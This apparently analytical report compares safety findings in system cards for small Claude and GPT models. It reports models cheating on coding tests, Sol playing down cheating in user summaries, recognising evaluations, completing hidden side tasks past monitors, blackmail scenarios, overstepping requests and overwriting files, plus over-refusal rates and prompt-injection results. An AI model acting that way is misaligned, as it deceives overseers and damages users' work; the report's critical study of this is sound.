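| Harmless requests refused (lower is better) | 0.02% | 4.26% | 0.02% | 0.08% |
| Stereotype test, ambiguous questions answered correctly | 98.0% | 88.8% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
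| Stereotype test, clear questions answered correctly | 71.2% | 76.7% | 82.2% | 90.7% |

Haiku 4.5 was much less likely than Haiku 3.5 to refuse a harmless question, such as one about the signs of radicalisation that parents should watch for. It also gave unsafe answers slightly more often (0.62% against 0.28%), but Anthropic found that this difference was not statistically significant. That finding is easiest to defend for the default mode, since Haiku 3.5 has no "extended thinking" mode, in which a model reasons at length before answering. In default mode the gap was 0.32 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.35 points if Anthropic's margins are 95% intervals.

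The additional unsafe answers were mostly about scientific subjects such as biological and radiological weapons. Haiku 3.5 refused to explain how to synthesise the smallpox virus, while Haiku 4.5 gave long warnings and then a theoretical outline. Anthropic judged the outline far too general to help anyone cause harm, but said it was working on making refusals more consistent.

Haiku 4.5 improved most in long conversations. Anthropic generated exchanges of up to 15 turns in which a user worked towards something harmful, for example by claiming to be a molecular biologist and then drifting from that story. Haiku 3.5 failed up to 25% of the time in some risk areas, while Haiku 4.5 failed no more than 5% in any of them. Anthropic gave no rates for the individual areas.

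The clearest regression in this part of the card is on the stereotype test. When a question left out the information needed to answer it, Haiku 4.5 was better than Haiku 3.5 at saying that it could not tell. But its accuracy on questions that did contain the answer fell by 5.5 points, to the lowest of the four models. Anthropic reported the fall in the text as well as in the table.

Anthropic also asked the models for arguments on both sides of political issues and compared each pair of answers. In default mode, Haiku 4.5 treated the sides substantially differently in 5.3% of pairs, the same as Sonnet 4.5 and far below Haiku 3.5's 38.7%. Across default and extended thinking modes combined, the rate was 10% for Haiku 4.5 and 3.3% for Sonnet 4.5. If Anthropic weighted the modes equally, Haiku 4.5's rate with extended thinking was nearly 15%, so it was less balanced in the mode that users choose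 for harder questions.

### Misuse and hidden instructions

Anthropic tested how the model responded to malicious requests in Claude Code, its programming agent. It used 49 forbidden prompts, on subjects such as malware and secret monitoring software, and 61 harmless or borderline ones, such as testing a website for weaknesses. It also tested the model's resistance to prompt injection.

| Test (higher is better) | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 3.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
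|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious coding requests refused, no added safeguards | 69.4% | 70.0% | 66.9% |
| The same, with the new safety instructions | 99.2% | 79.9% | 95.5% |
| Permitted security requests completed, no added safeguards | 88.9% | 82.0% | 97.5% |
| The same, with the new safety instructions | 87.7% | 66.6% | 100% |
| Injections resisted, email and document servers | 92.5% | 95.5% | 92.0% |
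| Injections resisted, command-line tools | 93.4% | 91.6% | 96.0% |
| Injections resisted, operating a computer | 72.2% | not supported | 78.0% |
| The same, with safety classifiers | 92.4% | not supported | 82.6% |

Without additional instructions, Haiku 4.5 failed to refuse almost a third of the malicious coding requests. Anthropic reduced this to less than 1% by adding instructions to the system prompt and the file-reading tool. A business that uses Haiku through the API with its own instructions should therefore expect a rate closer to a third. The results also depend on which requests are tested, since both Haiku models had scored 100% on an older set of malicious coding requests.

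Instructions hidden in emails and documents succeeded against Haiku 4.5 in 7.5% of attacks, up from 4.5% for its predecessor. Anthropic described the model's resistance as "within the range of previous models" and did not call this a regression. In the computer-use tests, Haiku 4.5 resisted attacks least well of the tested models without safeguards, but best with them. Anthropic also reported that Haiku 4.5 had some of the best scores among 25 model variants in tests by Gray Swan, which had run the jailbreaking contest for o3-mini.

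### Cheating on programming tasks

Reward hacking matters for a model that companies run in bulk with little supervision, because a program that passes its tests only by cheating can go unnoticed. Anthropic tested for reward hacking with two sets of tasks. The first contained programming problems on which earlier models had often written code that just recognised the test cases. The second contained impossible tasks, where the model had to either report failure or cheat.

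| Cheating rate (lower is better) | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 3.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems that invite cheating, judged by a classifier | 6% | 60% | 1% | 14% |
| Problems that invite cheating, judged by hidden tests | 3% | 38% | 1% | 7% |
| Impossible tasks, minimal instructions | 30% | 33% | 53% | 80% |
| Impossible tasks, model told not to cheat | 23% | 5% | 20% | 45% |

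Anthropic summarised this as an average rate about equal to Sonnet 4.5's and roughly half of Haiku 3.5's. It also said that Haiku 4.5 was more likely than Sonnet to write code for specific test cases. It did not discuss the last row, where Haiku 4.5 cheated more than four times as often as Haiku 3.5. Anthropic's caption says that Haiku 4.5 did better than Sonnet on impossible tasks, but it did so only with minimal instructions.

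Telling the models not to cheat reduced Sonnet's rate by more than half and Haiku 3.5's by more than four fifths, but Haiku 4.5's by less than a quarter. Anthropic does not give the number of tasks, so chance may explain part of the difference. But on these figures, a developer could not rely on a warning in the prompt to stop Haiku 4.5 from cheating.

### Better alignment scores than larger models

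Anthropic's main alignment test is an automated audit. Another model, in this case Sonnet 4.5, plays the user, writes system prompts, invents tools and their outputs, and rewinds conversations to try a different approach. It also grades the transcripts for behaviour such as deceiving or flattering users, cooperating with misuse, and attempting self-preservation.

Over 830 transcripts, Haiku 4.5 scored slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 on overall misaligned behaviour and much better than Haiku 3.5. Anthropic reported in its launch post, *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour was statistically significantly lower than those of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, making it "by this metric, our safest model yet".

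Anthropic was more cautious in the system card, writing that Haiku was probably a slight improvement on Sonnet but that it was not confident in such fine comparisons because of evaluation awareness. About 75 of the transcripts (9%) contained open speculation by Haiku that it might be in a test. That rate was somewhat higher than Sonnet's and over three times Opus 4.1's, even though Anthropic had filtered out unrealistic scenarios. In an earlier version of the audit without the filter, Haiku's rate was over seven times Opus 4.1's.

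Haiku 4.5's lower rate of misaligned behaviour is statistically significant, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but Haiku may have behaved better partly because it recognised more of the tests. That could more easily explain the small gap between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 than the large gap between Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 3.5.

Anthropic thought it "very unlikely" that evaluation awareness was hiding urgent problems. It gave three reasons: encouraging results from an interpretability study of Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet's good behaviour since its release, and Haiku's more limited abilities. Interpretability research examines the activity inside a neural network, so it can reveal things that the model does not write down. The first two reasons are about Sonnet, so the assessment of Haiku's alignment is partly carried over from that model. The two models' similar audit scores support doing this, but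 they came from the tests that evaluation awareness had put in doubt, so they are weak evidence that the models were similar inside.

The other alignment tests revealed smaller faults. Given a table of fictional performance figures, Haiku chose the best model when the names were hidden, but preferred a slightly worse one when that model was named Claude. It often warned that it might be biased, and did not favour Claude when the performance gap was large. In one of 30 open-ended audits, Haiku wrote a program that records keystrokes. Anthropic considered the code unsophisticated and not very concerning without signs of malicious intent.

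Anthropic also tested whether Haiku could complete a harmful side task without a monitoring model detecting it. With extended thinking on, Haiku usually revealed the task in its written reasoning, which the monitor could read. With thinking off, it succeeded occasionally, but less often than other recent Claude models.

### Why Anthropic withheld the blackmail results

Anthropic had previously reported results from three families of fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. It ran them on Haiku 4.5 but did not publish the full results. In all three families, Haiku often wrote that it thought it was in a test. The suite consists of many similar versions of the same three stories, so Anthropic expected that Haiku had also recognised the test in cases where it did not write this.

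Anthropic did disclose that Haiku behaved well at an "almost perfect" rate. In the handful of bad cases, Haiku may have misunderstood the scenario. The company treated only bad behaviour in the test as informative. It considered blackmail a serious concern even if the model suspected a test, whereas a model that behaves well in a test it recognises may be safe or may behave differently when it thinks the situation is real.

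According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Haiku 4.5 Achieves Perfect Alignment Evaluation Score*, Anthropic said in 2026 that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score, apparently on a version of the same evaluation. The 2025 card reported only an "almost perfect" rate, so Anthropic may have changed the test or stopped counting the odd cases as failures.

The perfect score does not remove the doubt about Haiku 4.5, because a model that recognised every scenario as a test could get the same score. Quantum Zeitgeist also reports that new training methods reduced misalignment from 22% to 3%. Anthropic trained models on examples of an assistant giving good reasons for behaving well, and on documents about its constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. The reduction suggests that training can change behaviour, but it would be relevant to the doubt about Haiku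 4.5 only if the models could not recognise the test.

A better check would make it harder for the model to know that it is being tested. Anthropic did this for Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing the internal signs of evaluation awareness and seeing how the model's behaviour changed. This work takes up about 12 pages of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model, according to the contents list. Anthropic decided not to do interpretability work on Haiku 4.5, to keep those resources for frontier models.

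### How Anthropic decided on ASL-2

Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 under ASL-3, the stricter set of safeguards in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It applied ASL-3 to Sonnet as a precaution, writing that it could not clearly rule out that the model could give the kind of help with weapons that requires those safeguards. To release Haiku under ASL-2, it therefore had to rule out the same risk for Haiku.

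Anthropic tested Haiku directly and compared it with Sonnet 4, which it had released under ASL-2 in May 2025. It tested several versions of Haiku, including some that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and published the results for the version that scored highest on most tests. This is stronger evidence than Google gave for most of its Flash models, which it cleared largely by comparing them with a larger model.

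| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory protocols | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| DNA and protein sequences | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Cloning scenarios | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Scientific figures | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Virology questions | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Hard software tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Hacking challenges solved within 30 attempts | 15 of 32 | 22 of 32 |

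Another test measured whether the models could get around the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. Haiku and Sonnet 4 both got full marks on three of the five criteria, and Haiku scored higher on a fourth, 0.94 to 0.84. On the fifth, the only one that recent models were still far from passing reliably, Haiku scored 0.5, slightly above the 0.42 scored by Sonnet 4.5, an ASL-3 model.

Anthropic acknowledged these exceptions and based its decision on the results as a whole. Haiku scored clearly below Sonnet 4 in three of the five groups of biology tests and lower on all the tests for the next level, ASL-4. On software tests, it scored below the 50% mark that Anthropic uses as a checkpoint for autonomy. Anthropic's policy sets no formal threshold for cyber capabilities.

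The two long virology tasks each have one part on designing genetic sequences and another on designing laboratory protocols, and the published totals match the product of the two scores. On the second task, Haiku scored 0.87 for protocols but only 0.19 for sequences, which multiply to about 0.17. Its protocol scores were slightly above Sonnet 4's on both tasks, and its 0.88 on the first was above Opus 4.1's 0.85. The very low total on the second task therefore reflects a single weakness, in sequence design, that did not appear on the first task. Anthropic concluded that Haiku could not design sequences reliably. This supports ASL-2, but less firmly than weakness at every step would.

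Anthropic did not hold trials with human participants or sessions in which experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. The lack of expert sessions matters because they were Google's main evidence that Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached the alert threshold for weapons. Anthropic also skipped tests on which earlier models had already reached the maximum score. The card's weapons results are all about biology, although the chapter's heading also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear risks.

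### What Anthropic left out compared with Sonnet 4.5

The card for Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, is at least 147 pages long, nearly four times as long as Haiku's. Sonnet is usually the middle tier, but Anthropic found that this version outperformed the larger Opus 4.1 on many tests, so it was close to a flagship at the time.

The content-safety and prompt-injection tests are largely the same in both cards. As with Haiku, Anthropic relied mainly on automated tests to choose Sonnet's safety level, because it had not judged Sonnet "notably more capable" under its policy. The dangerous-capability tests therefore differ mostly in number. For autonomous AI research, Sonnet went through the same software tasks as Haiku, plus two further sets of research tests and a survey of staff who had used it. Sonnet's card also has a 14-page chapter on cyber capabilities, whereas Haiku's has one short test.

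The two cards differ most in their coverage of alignment. The Sonnet card has 65 pages on it, including about 26 on interpretability, and lists the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research as outside testers. The Haiku card has about 12 pages on alignment and welfare together. Anthropic did not consider Haiku a frontier model, so it did not give government partners access before release. The only outside test of Haiku was Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark.

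Anthropic also did not run a full welfare assessment, which looks for signs that a model might have experiences that matter morally. It reported that, compared with earlier models, Haiku expressed less emotion and was more willing to take on tasks when it could opt out. Anthropic was unsure what these differences meant.

Anthropic explained that it concentrates its alignment and welfare work on models that advance what AI can do. It continued this focus in November, when it again published a comprehensive alignment assessment, this time for Claude Opus 4.5, that covered evaluation awareness. Concentrating on these models makes sense for new kinds of catastrophic risk, which are more likely to appear first in the most capable models.

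It is a weaker reason for leaving out Sonnet's chapter on honesty, which covers tests on obscure facts and questions with false premises. OpenAI had written six months earlier that smaller models tend to hallucinate more. Haiku 4.5's card gives no hallucination rate, so a company choosing the model for customer support could not tell from the card how often the model would invent an answer.

### Claude Haiku 5.5

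Haiku 4.5 remained the newest Haiku for almost a year. Anthropic launched its successor, Haiku 5.5, on 7 October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO*. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Haiku 5.5*, lists the price for shorter prompts as $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. This is a tenth of Haiku 4.5's price and the same as GPT-6 Luna's launch price.

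Haiku 5.5 also has its own system card. Anthropic (2026) summarises it on its Transparency Hub and gives new results for Haiku 4.5 that are much worse than those in the 2025 card. On a benchmark built by Gray Swan and two government institutes, an attacker with 15 attempts had an 83.2% chance of getting a hidden instruction past Haiku 4.5, compared with 7.1% for Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% for Opus 5.5. An automated attacker trained on earlier Claude models succeeded against Haiku 4.5 in 58% of its attempts in programming tasks and 19% in computer use. Fewer than one in 1,000 of its attempts succeeded against Haiku 5.5.

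These attacks differed from those of 2025, so the results do not contradict the old card. But they do mean that customers can't rely on the card's resistance rates of over 90% to predict how Haiku 4.5 would cope with a determined attacker. The measured rate of unjustified refusals also changed with the test, from 0.02% for Haiku 4.5 in the 2025 card to 3.05% in the newer comparison, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026).

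Anthropic added a test that the 2025 card did not have, in which models are asked to carry out harmful computer-use tasks, such as collecting people's data without permission. Haiku 4.5 refused 58.9% of them. Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6%, slightly more than the larger Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which each refused 79.5%. In Claude Code, Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of malicious requests, again more than Opus 5.5.

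Help Net Security reports that Haiku 5.5 did worse than Haiku 4.5 in long conversations about weapons when testers used the API without a system prompt, but gives no rates. Anthropic also found weaknesses in conversations about self-harm and eating disorders, and advised developers who use the API to add their own safeguards. News reports differ on the alignment results. The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Haiku 5.5, its third AI model in a month* describes improvements on all the evaluations, while ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Its Fastest Model, At 75% Lower Cost* (2026) describes improvements on "almost all" of them.

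The regression on weapons matters more because Haiku 5.5 is more capable. Anthropic treats it as meeting what the company now calls its CB-1 threshold, which means the model could significantly help a person with only basic technical training make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic therefore released it with automated filters that try to detect and block requests for such help. The company had ruled out the need for ASL-3 protection against a very similar risk in Haiku 4.5. Tests of the model alone do not include Haiku 5.5's filters, so the public service may be safer than the regression suggests.

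Anthropic again used only automated tests of dangerous capabilities. On four tests related to CB-1, Haiku 5.5 roughly matched or beat Sonnet 5 but scored below Opus 5. For the higher CB-2 threshold, which concerns new weapons, Anthropic relied on its conclusions about larger models. It estimated that Haiku was much less capable than Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, none of which had reached CB-2. It reported an exception in one part of a test, where Haiku predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than Mythos 5.1 but struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences.

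Anthropic was more careful about carrying over conclusions on alignment than in 2025, writing that "a less capable model can still pose this kind of risk". It rated the risk of Haiku 5.5 causing catastrophic harm through unintended behaviour as low. In one sabotage test where the monitor could not read the models' reasoning, Haiku 5.5 completed a harmful side task undetected 6% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5. Haiku often declined to try, and the monitor caught most of the attempts it did make.

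## The smaller models in the GPT-5 and GPT-6 families

OpenAI has changed how it documents small models several times. In August 2025 it put most results for the smaller GPT-5 models in an appendix. In summer 2026 it covered GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna in one 80-page system card, and for the first time treated small models as High in dangerous capabilities. By October it was documenting GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra in updates and addenda. Small models received more tests over this period, but most of the alignment research and outside testing in the GPT-5.6 card still covered only the flagship.

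### GPT-5 mini and nano

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a group of models behind one chat window. A fast model, gpt-5-main, answers most questions, and a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, takes the harder ones. The smaller models are gpt-5-main-mini, gpt-5-thinking-mini and, for developers, gpt-5-thinking-nano. OpenAI presented gpt-5-thinking-mini as the successor to o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-nano as the successor to GPT-4.1 nano, which had no system card.

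OpenAI wrote that the GPT-5 system card "focuses primarily" on the two larger models and that the appendix contains the evaluations of the others. In the main chapters, the tables on jailbreaks, flattery and deception have no columns for mini or nano. The deception table, for example, shows that gpt-5-thinking misled the user 17% of the time on impossible programming tasks, compared with 47% for o3. A customer replacing o4-mini with GPT-5 mini could not tell from that table whether the smaller model had improved as much.

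OpenAI included mini and nano in its main chapter on factual errors. The table below shows results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI published the first two columns. The other two are calculated from these, assuming both rates are shares of all the questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% |
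| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 74% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |

Mini gave fewer wrong answers than the flagship, but only because it declined to answer about half the questions. When it did answer, it was wrong more often than the flagship. Nano answered far fewer questions than o4-mini but was wrong almost as often when it did answer.

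GPT-5 mini answered slightly fewer questions correctly than o4-mini but gave about a third as many wrong answers. As in the earlier comparison with o3-mini, most of the difference arose because o4-mini guessed more often.

OpenAI also reported that gpt-5-main, the faster of the two larger models, did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI reviewed the sexual content and judged the violations to be low in severity. For threatening hate speech, it pointed out that o4-mini had a similar score of 0.724, which only shows that another OpenAI model had the same weakness.

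OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High for biological and chemical risk as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It did not treat mini or nano as High. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that the smaller GPT-5.6 models were the first of its smaller models to be designated High in any category. This implies that GPT-5.4 mini and nano, from March 2026, were not High either.

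### Why OpenAI treated Terra and Luna as High

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 to only a small group of trusted partners because the Trump administration had asked it to hold back a full release, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna in Limited Preview* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated 9 July, but a note in it records a correction to some charts on 27 June, so OpenAI had published a version within a day of the preview.

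OpenAI treated the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. It judged all three below High in AI self-improvement.

The biology rating depended on four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, each with a pass mark based on experts' scores. The best GPT-5.6 model passed three of them:

| Test | Pass mark | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|
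| Virology questions about failed experiments | 31% | 55.5% (Sol) |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.0% (Sol) |
| Knowledge that experts seldom write down | 80% | 84.1% (Terra) |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 43.5% (Sol) |

OpenAI suspected that two of the three tests the models passed had become too easy to be informative. It called the High rating a precaution and said that studies of people working in real laboratories might change it. Terra's lead over Sol on the third test is weak evidence that it knew more, because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. OpenAI did this so that a cautious model would not look less capable than it was, but it means that a model can score higher by refusing more often.

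Luna's cybersecurity rating is easier to justify. OpenAI used 63 hacking challenges that had been difficult for an earlier model. Sol solved 96.7%, Terra scored between GPT-5.5 and Sol, and Luna scored between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. All three passed the threshold for High. OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.4 as High, so it could hardly rate Luna lower when it scored better on the same test. More small models will probably reach High this way, because the threshold stays fixed while cheap models catch up with older flagships.

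OpenAI tested only Sol to rule out the Critical level. It gave the model a large amount of computing time to search widely used, well-defended software for security holes. Sol found promising leads over several days but did not produce a complete working attack. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below Critical and applied that conclusion to Terra and Luna because both were smaller and had scored lower on the hacking challenges. This inference is better supported than Google's for Gemini 3.6 Flash because OpenAI compared the models on a test in the same area of risk.

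OpenAI was less explicit about biology. Its tables for the three Critical-level tests, which involve designing proteins and DNA, have results for Sol but not for Terra or Luna. Sol was far below the mark on two of them. On the third, predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble, it scored 0.529 against a mark of 0.600. OpenAI concluded that none of the three models reached the Critical level, but did not explain why Sol's results also applied to the others.

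### How Luna compares with Sol

Most tests of ordinary safety have separate scores for all three models. The table shows the main differences and includes GPT-5.5, the previous flagship, for comparison.

| Test (higher is better) | GPT-5.5 | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts about gore answered acceptably | 80.0% | 70.8% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| Hard prompts about extremism | 92.5% | 96.2% | 98.1% | 98.1% |
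| Acceptable messages in long conversations about self-harm | 86.8% | 85.6% | 94.7% | 90.5% |
| Hidden instructions resisted, search and other tools | not given | 91.0% | 94.6% | 89.7% |
| User's changes to files left intact | 88% | 83% | 81% | 73% |
| The same, with the task completed correctly | 44% | 44% | 37% | 32% |
| Severe biological requests answered safely | 95.8% | 94.3% | 95.0% | 94.6% |
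| Harmless biology requests answered | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| HealthBench Professional, a test of medical advice (out of 100) | 51.8 | 60.5 | 57.7 | 55.7 |

Luna did slightly better than Sol in six of the eight categories of forbidden content, but some of these leads mean very little. All the published extremism scores are multiples of 1/53, which suggests that the test had 53 prompts and that Luna was ahead of Sol by one answer.

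The gore scores differ more. OpenAI's gore policy covers graphic or gratuitous imagery, and Luna broke it on 41.5% of the hard prompts, about twice as often as GPT-5.5. Judging by the scores, the test seems to have had 65 prompts. If so, Luna scored about 2.7 standard errors below GPT-5.5 and Terra about 2.6, so chance is a poor explanation for either difference. Sol scored only about 1.2 standard errors below, which could easily be chance. OpenAI wrote that the series performed similarly to earlier models "with the exception of gore". It did not explain the regression or mention that the cheaper models regressed more, but it noted that ChatGPT further restricts gore for users OpenAI believes may be under 18.

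Luna's handling of files is the more important weakness for programmers. OpenAI tests this by inserting a user's changes into a project and checking whether the model completes its task without overwriting them. Luna failed to protect the changes 27% of the time, compared with 17% for Sol and 12% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be careful, but for GPT-5.6 it dropped them and relied on training. That may partly explain why Luna and Sol did worse than GPT-5.5, but it doesn't explain the gap between Luna and Sol. OpenAI said only that its larger models do better on such complex tasks. It recommends Luna for writing code under Sol's direction, so developers who follow that advice have reason to keep backups.

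OpenAI acknowledged a "slight safety regression" from GPT-5.5 to Luna in refusing dangerous biology requests. Luna answered 5.4% of the most severe requests unsafely, up from 4.2% for GPT-5.5, but it also refused fewer harmless biology questions (1.1%, down from 8.3%). Google had described a similar trade-off for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but OpenAI published the rates, so readers can judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile. On cybersecurity requests taken from real use, Luna gave safe answers 98.6% of the time, compared with 92.8% for GPT-5.5.

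The web version of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also includes tests that OpenAI added on 3 August, after launch, using an automated attacker called GPT-Red. GPT-Red learns to find new prompt injections through repeated practice against other models, so it is a harder test than the known attacks behind the scores above.

### What "tailored" safeguards means

OpenAI wrote that it had tailored its biology and cybersecurity safeguards to each model's capabilities. In practice, all three models share most of these safeguards, but Luna lacks one that Sol and Terra have.

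- All three models have safety training that teaches them to refuse dangerous requests.
- Sol and Terra also have activation classifiers, which watch the numerical activity inside the model as it writes. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it. OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model. Luna has none.
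- A two-stage monitor scans conversations with all three. A fast classifier looks for biology and cybersecurity topics, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether to block the answer. For Luna, the first stage is an updated version of the classifier OpenAI used with GPT-5.5. Sol and Terra have that classifier as well as one based on activations.
- OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly seek dangerous help, and it offers vetted researchers fewer restrictions.

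There is a good case for giving Luna less protection in cybersecurity. GPT-5.5 solved more of the hacking challenges than Luna, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 with an older version of the same classifier. Luna is therefore less capable and has at least comparable protection. The case is weaker if attackers can make up for Luna's lower ability by making more attempts, since each attempt costs much less with Luna.

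On a set of difficult examples, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology conversations and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. OpenAI did not break these results down by model, so readers cannot tell whether the system catches fewer conversations without the activation classifiers. OpenAI may have measured this, since it has a longer internal report on the safeguards and left details that might help attackers out of what it published.

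The cheaper models may also receive requests that Sol's safeguards have blocked. OpenAI warned that Sol's stricter cyber protections would stop some harmless work, so it gave users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex an easy way to retry a prompt on a "lower-capability" model. People with bad intentions can use the same option, so it is safe only if the second model is too weak to cause serious harm or has adequate safeguards of its own.

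### Tests that covered only Sol

The GPT-5.6 card has long chapters on alignment, but hardly any of the findings in them are about Luna.

| Type of test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content, prompt injection, damage to files, medical advice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hacking challenges for the High threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to control its own written reasoning | Yes | Yes | No |
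| Simulated use in ChatGPT and in OpenAI's own coding work | Yes | No | No |
| Whether monitors can detect bad behaviour from the reasoning | Yes | No | No |
| Outside tests by SecureBio, Irregular, METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute | Yes | No | No |

The lack of simulation results for the small models is a serious omission. In these simulations, OpenAI has a new model write a new final answer to past ChatGPT conversations, then counts the violations to estimate how often the model would break the rules in ordinary use. For Sol, it predicted about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 answers. OpenAI said it was still expanding the technique and had evaluated "GPT-5.6 Sol only" for this card. Luna has scores only on deliberately hard prompts, which do not show how often it would fail in the bulk work it is meant for.

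OpenAI also simulated coding work by its own staff, and Sol went beyond users' requests more often than GPT-5.5 did, although the rate remained low. In the card's introduction, OpenAI describes this as a tendency of "GPT-5.6", but the evidence is about Sol. OpenAI suspected that Sol did this partly because it was more persistent at high reasoning settings. If Luna is less persistent, it may exceed its instructions less often, but its results on overwriting files suggest that it could do more damage through carelessness.

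The one alignment test that covered both Sol and Terra gave different results for them. OpenAI asked the models to follow rules about their written reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. A model that cannot do this would probably also struggle to hide bad intentions from a monitor that reads its reasoning. Sol succeeded 1.3% of the time when its reasoning was around 5,000 tokens long, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Terra's ability remained low, like that of earlier models, and Luna's result is unknown.

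The outside testers raised concerns about Sol that would be worth checking in the cheaper models. METR detected so much cheating by Sol in its programming tasks that it did not consider its measurement of Sol's abilities reliable. The UK AI Security Institute found that Sol tried to cheat in 12% of its attempts at cybersecurity tasks, slightly less often than GPT-5.5. In the institute's machine-learning tasks with impossible targets, Sol often played down or left out its cheating in its summary for the user, although it described its actions as cheating in its reasoning. If Luna does the same, a company that gives it thousands of small jobs could miss the cheating, because the company is unlikely to read the reasoning behind each job.

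### The August replacement for GPT-5.5 Instant

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, the model ChatGPT used for quick answers, with new versions of Sol and Luna. Plus and Pro subscribers got Sol, while free users and Go subscribers got a new default model, evidently Luna. The July versions remained in Codex and ChatGPT Work, so two different models named GPT-5.6 Luna were in use. OpenAI's 28-page *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) distinguishes them by month.

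OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, because most ChatGPT users would get answers at those settings. It ran the capability tests at the highest settings to see the most the models could do. This makes the results more useful than running all the tests at a single setting would.

| Share of acceptable answers (higher is better) | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | Sol, August | Luna, August |
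|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts about gore | 82.7% | 76.5% | 86.5% |
| Hard prompts about sexual content | 97.0% | 91.4% | 97.4% |
| Images combined with extremist requests | 98.2% | 95.0% | 93.0% |
| Long conversations about self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Long conversations about emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Users under 18: eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| Users under 18: age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 72.5% | 86.5% | 85.7% |

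Both new models did worse than GPT-5.5 Instant in long conversations about self-harm, where another model plays a user who pushes for harmful answers. Luna broke the rules in 8.9% of its messages, compared with 3.3% for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI called Sol's decline statistically significant but did not discuss Luna's, although the two models' scores were only one point apart. It reported no increase in undesirable responses in trials with real users and said it would investigate the discrepancy. The trials are reassuring about typical conversations, but they may have included few of the long, persistent ones that the test imitates.

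Luna scored worse than the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant but better than the two earlier versions, which scored 83.9% at first and 85.2% after an update in May. Free users were moving from the June version, so for them Luna was a decline on this measure.

OpenAI also reported a "minor regression" for Luna on images combined with extremist requests, which it said had low statistical significance. It described Luna as comparable to the June model "with the exception of gore", without saying whether Luna was better or worse there. According to the table, Luna was better, so the July version's weakness did not appear here. This does not prove that OpenAI had fixed the weakness, because the reasoning settings were different and the prompts may have been too.

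The tests for users under 18 were new. OpenAI drew the prompts from some of its hardest real cases and judged the answers by stricter rules than it uses for adults. Luna improved by 17.5 points on eating disorders but still broke the rules in 19% of cases. OpenAI described gains in some categories and then wrote that no differences were statistically significant. If that includes the 17.5-point gain, the eating disorder test probably had no more than about 50 prompts. OpenAI may instead have meant that there were no significant regressions.

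OpenAI reported that Luna made more than 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult medical, legal and financial questions, and about 30% fewer on two other sets. Sol made roughly 60% fewer on all three. On the medical benchmark HealthBench Professional, Luna scored 44.1 and the original GPT-5.5 Instant scored 38.4. Sol, which was available to paying users, scored 54.0.

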